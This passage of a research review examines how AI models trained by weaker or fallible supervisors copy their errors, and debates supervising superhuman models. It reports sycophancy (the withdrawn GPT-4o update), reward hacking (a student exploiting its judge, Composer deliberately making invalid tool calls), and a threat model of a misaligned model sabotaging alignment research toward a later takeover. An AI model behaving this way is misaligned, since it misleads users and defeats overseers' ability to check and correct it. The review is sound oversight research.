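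Experiments with small models remain useful for comparing methods and finding out when systematic errors spread, but they don't provide an error rate or PGR that a developer could apply to human supervisors.

#### Predicting the verdict instead of the truth

Imitation is a particular concern when people make systematic mistakes, such as those caused by a common misconception. The student then fits their labels better by predicting what they would answer than by answering truthfully, as with the supervisor that got every long statement wrong. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the best predictor of human answers also predicts their systematic errors.

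The argument shows which rule fits the labels better, but not which rule the student will learn. A pretrained student may already distinguish true statements from false ones and need only a few labels to learn that the task calls for it. Learning exactly when people are wrong could take more labels or more training. This reasoning supports elicitation, and it is consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that students copied more of their supervisors' mistakes as training continued.

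Sceptics question the assumption that truth is easier for a model to find than human opinion, because predicting text often depends on what the writer believes, whether or not it is true. But human writing also includes experts correcting misconceptions, so pretraining gives the model practice at predicting both truth and opinion. The balance probably varies by subject, and a student could answer truthfully about chemistry while copying its supervisors' opinions about which research is promising.

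Wen and colleagues' programming experiment offers some evidence that students learn to anticipate human evaluators. After training, the student's wrong programs often passed tests that evaluators had only just written, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the student may have learned to predict such tests. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles two simple cases will often handle other simple ones, even if the student has learned nothing about evaluators.

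Models also sometimes abandon a right answer when a person questions it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that RLHF teaches models to treat a request to reconsider as evidence of a mistake. That inference is often sensible, since people tend to question wrong answers. But a model that has learned it may also defer when the person is mistaken, and an observer who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell this from a genuine correction. The study did not examine the models' internals, so its explanation is a hypothesis.

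A more direct test would train a student on people's answers to questions affected by a known misconception, then ask it new questions of the same kind. If the student answered correctly before training but repeated the misconception afterward, it would have learned to predict its supervisors' answers instead of giving correct ones.

### Supervising models far beyond human ability

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that success with current models is little evidence of how well people can supervise models whose work is too complex for them to understand. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned. He thinks this is partly because people can still read a record of what a model did, recognise a problem and correct it. When people can no longer understand the work, they lose the ground truth they need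 to make these corrections.

In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who co-authored Burns and colleagues' study, similarly describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman.

One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues for optimism because an aligned model can help supervise a slightly more capable one, which can help supervise the next, so people don't have to supervise a far stronger model directly. The commenter also argues that each new model is weaker than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early. Pretraining, in the commenter's view, already gives models a detailed concept of goodness, and developers can learn from failures along the way.

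Bowman and colleagues' trial supports part of this argument, because people did better with an unreliable assistant than without one. But it tested only one step, with an assistant that wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Burns and colleagues' chains of models helped in chess but not in reward modelling, which is probably the closest of their three tasks to judging whether a model behaves well.

Errors could also accumulate. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on its values correctly, ten generations in a row succeed about 82% of the time. People could improve those odds by correcting failures, but only if they can recognise them.

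Hubinger agrees that supervision in small steps is the main hope, and thinks it may work. The objection is that a misaligned model could sabotage the research used to align its successor. Even a model that could not take over the world itself could train the next model to share its goals and leave the takeover to that model. Hubinger also expects the gap in ability between successive generations to grow, which would make each step harder than the last.

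Another commenter disputes that prediction, partly because of measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, and this length has been growing exponentially. Suppose it doubles with each generation. If someone takes a task that the new model completes half the time and splits it into two equal parts, the old model has a 50% chance of completing each part and a 25% chance of completing both. This is true of every generation, so the gap stays constant by this measure.

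Hubinger replies that some tasks can't be split this way, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one of them. This disagreement is central because people may be able to supervise models well beyond their own ability if they can divide difficult supervision into smaller judgements, but checking the parts won't reveal an important mistake that only someone who understands the whole can see.

The two sides also disagree about looking inside models. The first commenter notes that probes have detected deception in models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A similar probe had detected flawed code from a deliberately compromised model almost perfectly, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their programming student, it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that ordinary training had made convincing. Success with planted deception is therefore weak evidence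 that a probe will work on misleading behaviour that nobody planted. Hubinger still considers research on models' internal workings one of the most promising ways to keep getting feedback when people can no longer judge behaviour directly.

#### Yudkowsky and Irving

Yudkowsky and Irving discussed the problem for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them can align superhuman AI. Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

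Yudkowsky's argument about systematic errors seriously challenges any kind of human feedback. If training is powerful enough to produce whatever behavior people reward, it can also produce behavior they reward by mistake, and more feedback from the same people doesn't remove those mistakes.

Debate is meant to narrow what people have to judge to the point in dispute. A model earns reward for exposing flaws in its opponent's argument, so a more capable model should get better at finding mistakes as well as hiding them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), including Irving, acknowledge that the case for debate depends on three conditions that researchers have yet to meet: the models must explore enough possible behaviours during training, researchers must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and people must provide good input.

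If people make systematic errors even on the small disputed points, a debater can steer the argument towards those errors, and Yudkowsky's objection applies again. The objection is much weaker if people are reliable on those points and the opponent can find every important flaw. The trials with people have used short reading questions, so they provide little evidence about which case would hold for a long technical argument.

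Paul Christiano, who led the early development of RLHF at OpenAI, is less confident than either optimists or committed sceptics. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and repairs to faulty rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

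Hubinger also supports using AI for this research, but warns that people would still have to align the AIs doing it and give them feedback. For proposals like those in TASTE, that feedback would come from experts who agree with each other only about three quarters of the time, even on pairs they feel sure about.

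## Observations from production training

AI companies publish very little about how often the supervisors in their own training runs are wrong. Most public error rates come from researchers who tested open verification software on a fixed collection of answers. Training studies provide little evidence about the largest models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, and few students had more than 32 billion parameters. The public evidence about production models consists of a handful of failures that companies chose to describe.

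### Rule-based checkers, unit tests and model judges

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a student's solution and compares it with an answer key. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the key says "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on a particularly hard dataset. If half of all answers are right, the averages give a $J$ of about 0.85. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted only 47% of right answers.

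Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at rejected answers instead. A small model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and a checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models marked these again, and both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%), which Xu and colleagues counted as right. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrongful rejections were words in the answer or the key, formatting, and differences in notation.

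*TinyV*'s abstract describes the figure as a share of all the model's answers, which makes the checker look much worse than it was. The model generated about a million answers, so the checker wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them. It accepted at most about 90% of the correct answers, which is close to Huang and colleagues' average.

Xu and colleagues also regraded students' answers during reinforcement learning on 5,000 hard problems, where the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of answers on average. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for 50% of the questions, but the true figure was 35%. A student learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so 15% of the questions were wasted even though the student had solved them at least once. According to Gupta and Joshi, using a small model to recheck rejected answers raised the trained student's average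 score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers graded the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. If a study names its checker but not the configuration, readers can tell little about the checker's error rate.

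Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests omit. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, about 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 29%. On another standard set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests had errors too. Tests written by language models can be too strict. In one sample, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

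Language models that mark answers tend to accept too many. The table shows error rates from several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, with $J$ calculated from them.

| Verifier and task | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, competition mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
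| Weak judge with a list of criteria, medicine | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria, science | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The AceMath model is an exception to the pattern, possibly because artificial errors are easier to spot than a real student's. All these $J$ values are well above zero, so under Rad and colleagues' theory each verifier would improve a student if the verifier's errors were random.

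A judge's errors are not random, and they can become much more frequent when an answer exploits the judge's weakness. Single symbols and stock openings raised the average share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show whether a student can learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Its precision and recall improved, but a student trained with it learned to exploit it and scored 55.6% at best. A student trained with the original, less accurate judge reached 57.3%.

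### The same verifier with a stronger student

A verifier's error rate also depends on whose answers it marks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models mark one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The share of right answers that verifiers accepted generally varied much less. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right answers from both models, its $J$ would be 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger one.

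Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect without solving the problem. Strong models are more likely to miss a case early and then reason correctly, so the solution looks sound. A separate language model counted surface errors such as contradictions, which were rarer in the stronger models' solutions.

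Faulty answer keys could also account for some of the drop. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong may actually be correct, and the verifier is right to accept those.

When Zhou and colleagues used a verifier to filter a strong model's answers, the share that were correct rose by at most about 10 percentage points, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, which fails when the problem is too hard for them. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

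Supervisor quality therefore depends on the student and the set of questions, and a $J$ measured before training may overstate how useful the verifier will be once the student has improved. But Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, not one student at different points in training. Gupta and Joshi regard the same kind of drift as only a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key. Huang and colleagues' results offer some support for that hypothesis, since their rule-based checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models. Those models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match to a key.

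The clearest case of drift within a single training run comes from a student that used the majority vote among its own answers as the answer key. The accuracy of its rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 updates, while the rewards themselves kept rising. A separate verifier might not deteriorate this way, because its judgements don't change as the student trains.

### Wrong answers in Claude's training data

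Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, contains a rare example of a supervisor's error in production training. On a geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle correctly as 24, but then answered 48. Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong.

Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with incorrect keys. Its researchers traced the 48 back through the model's internal features and found that a feature promoting that answer was already active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything. A tool that translates internal activity into words also described 48 as the standard answer to the problem. Both findings suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

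This fits the theoretical prediction that a student learns the wrong answer to a question with a faulty key. It also shows that a student can copy a supervisor's mistake without losing the ability to solve the problem. Anthropic did not see this distressed back-and-forth in ordinary pilot use. The system card doesn't give the share of training problems with wrong keys, so readers can't use the example to estimate how much such errors reduce accuracy.

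### A weak-to-strong method tried on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues' AI agents found several methods that worked with a student of 4 billion parameters. The researchers then tried one of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of comparisons between chat replies. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. This figure may be slightly too high, because they picked the best of several configurations.

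The method weighs each label against the untrained student's own prediction. To get this prediction, Wen and colleagues had the student choose reply A or reply B with a single token, and measured how much more probable one choice was than the other. On the production data, they found these differences too small to be useful for correcting the labels.

In the earlier Bayes example, the student's prior of 0.2 for reply A outweighed a label of A. If the prior is 0.48 and the labeller is the same, the target for A is 0.62 after a label of A and 0.32 after a label of B. The target then follows the label in both cases, so the method differs little from training on the original labels.

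Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had an opinion they failed to draw out. They had not tried letting the model reason before it chose, or scoring the replies by the probabilities it gives to longer passages of text. If either approach produced clearer preferences, the method might still work.

Anthropic's summary says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, but its technical account identifies a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, where the best method had reached 0.97. If the technical account is right, the method that carried over from chat to both mathematics and code has no published test at production scale. Neither account gives a PGR for Sonnet 4, so the size of the gap to be recovered is also unclear.

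A weaker model has since helped train a production model in a different way. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had designed alignment training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap between that early version and a perfect score on a set of safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

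Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,000 training examples for Opus 4.8 from templates and public datasets, rather than labeling answers for Opus 4.8 to imitate. Sonnet 5 could also test each attempt against the benchmarks. The result is evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one when it has a reliable measure of success, which weak supervisors usually lack. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

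### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings may have contributed to sycophancy in a ChatGPT update. The company's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

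An invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal is as accurate as before. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

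OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the reward, so it was likely to share their bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called that decision wrong.

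OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, the weakness that *RLHS* tried to correct. The episode also resembles Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators, and it shows that the problem can get past a major developer's checks and reach the public.

OpenAI's update can't show that the ratings were the cause, because it also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem together. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and its account describes no such experiment.

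### Disclosures from 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer on signals from people using the product. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately, probably because discarded examples could not be penalised for failure. The error was in the rule for choosing which examples to score, so even a perfectly accurate verifier would not have prevented this behaviour.

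Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for programming, where a user often finds out quickly whether the code works. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample for conversation, where people can like an answer that is bad for them.

OpenAI's most detailed investigation concerned a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

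OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for the GPT-4o update, because comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the explanation.

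The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it thinks reusing models' own answers as training data reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so a supervisor's error can persist after that supervisor is no longer used.

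OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Because OpenAI made both changes, a drop in goblin mentions in a later model would not be enough to tell how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the recycled answers.
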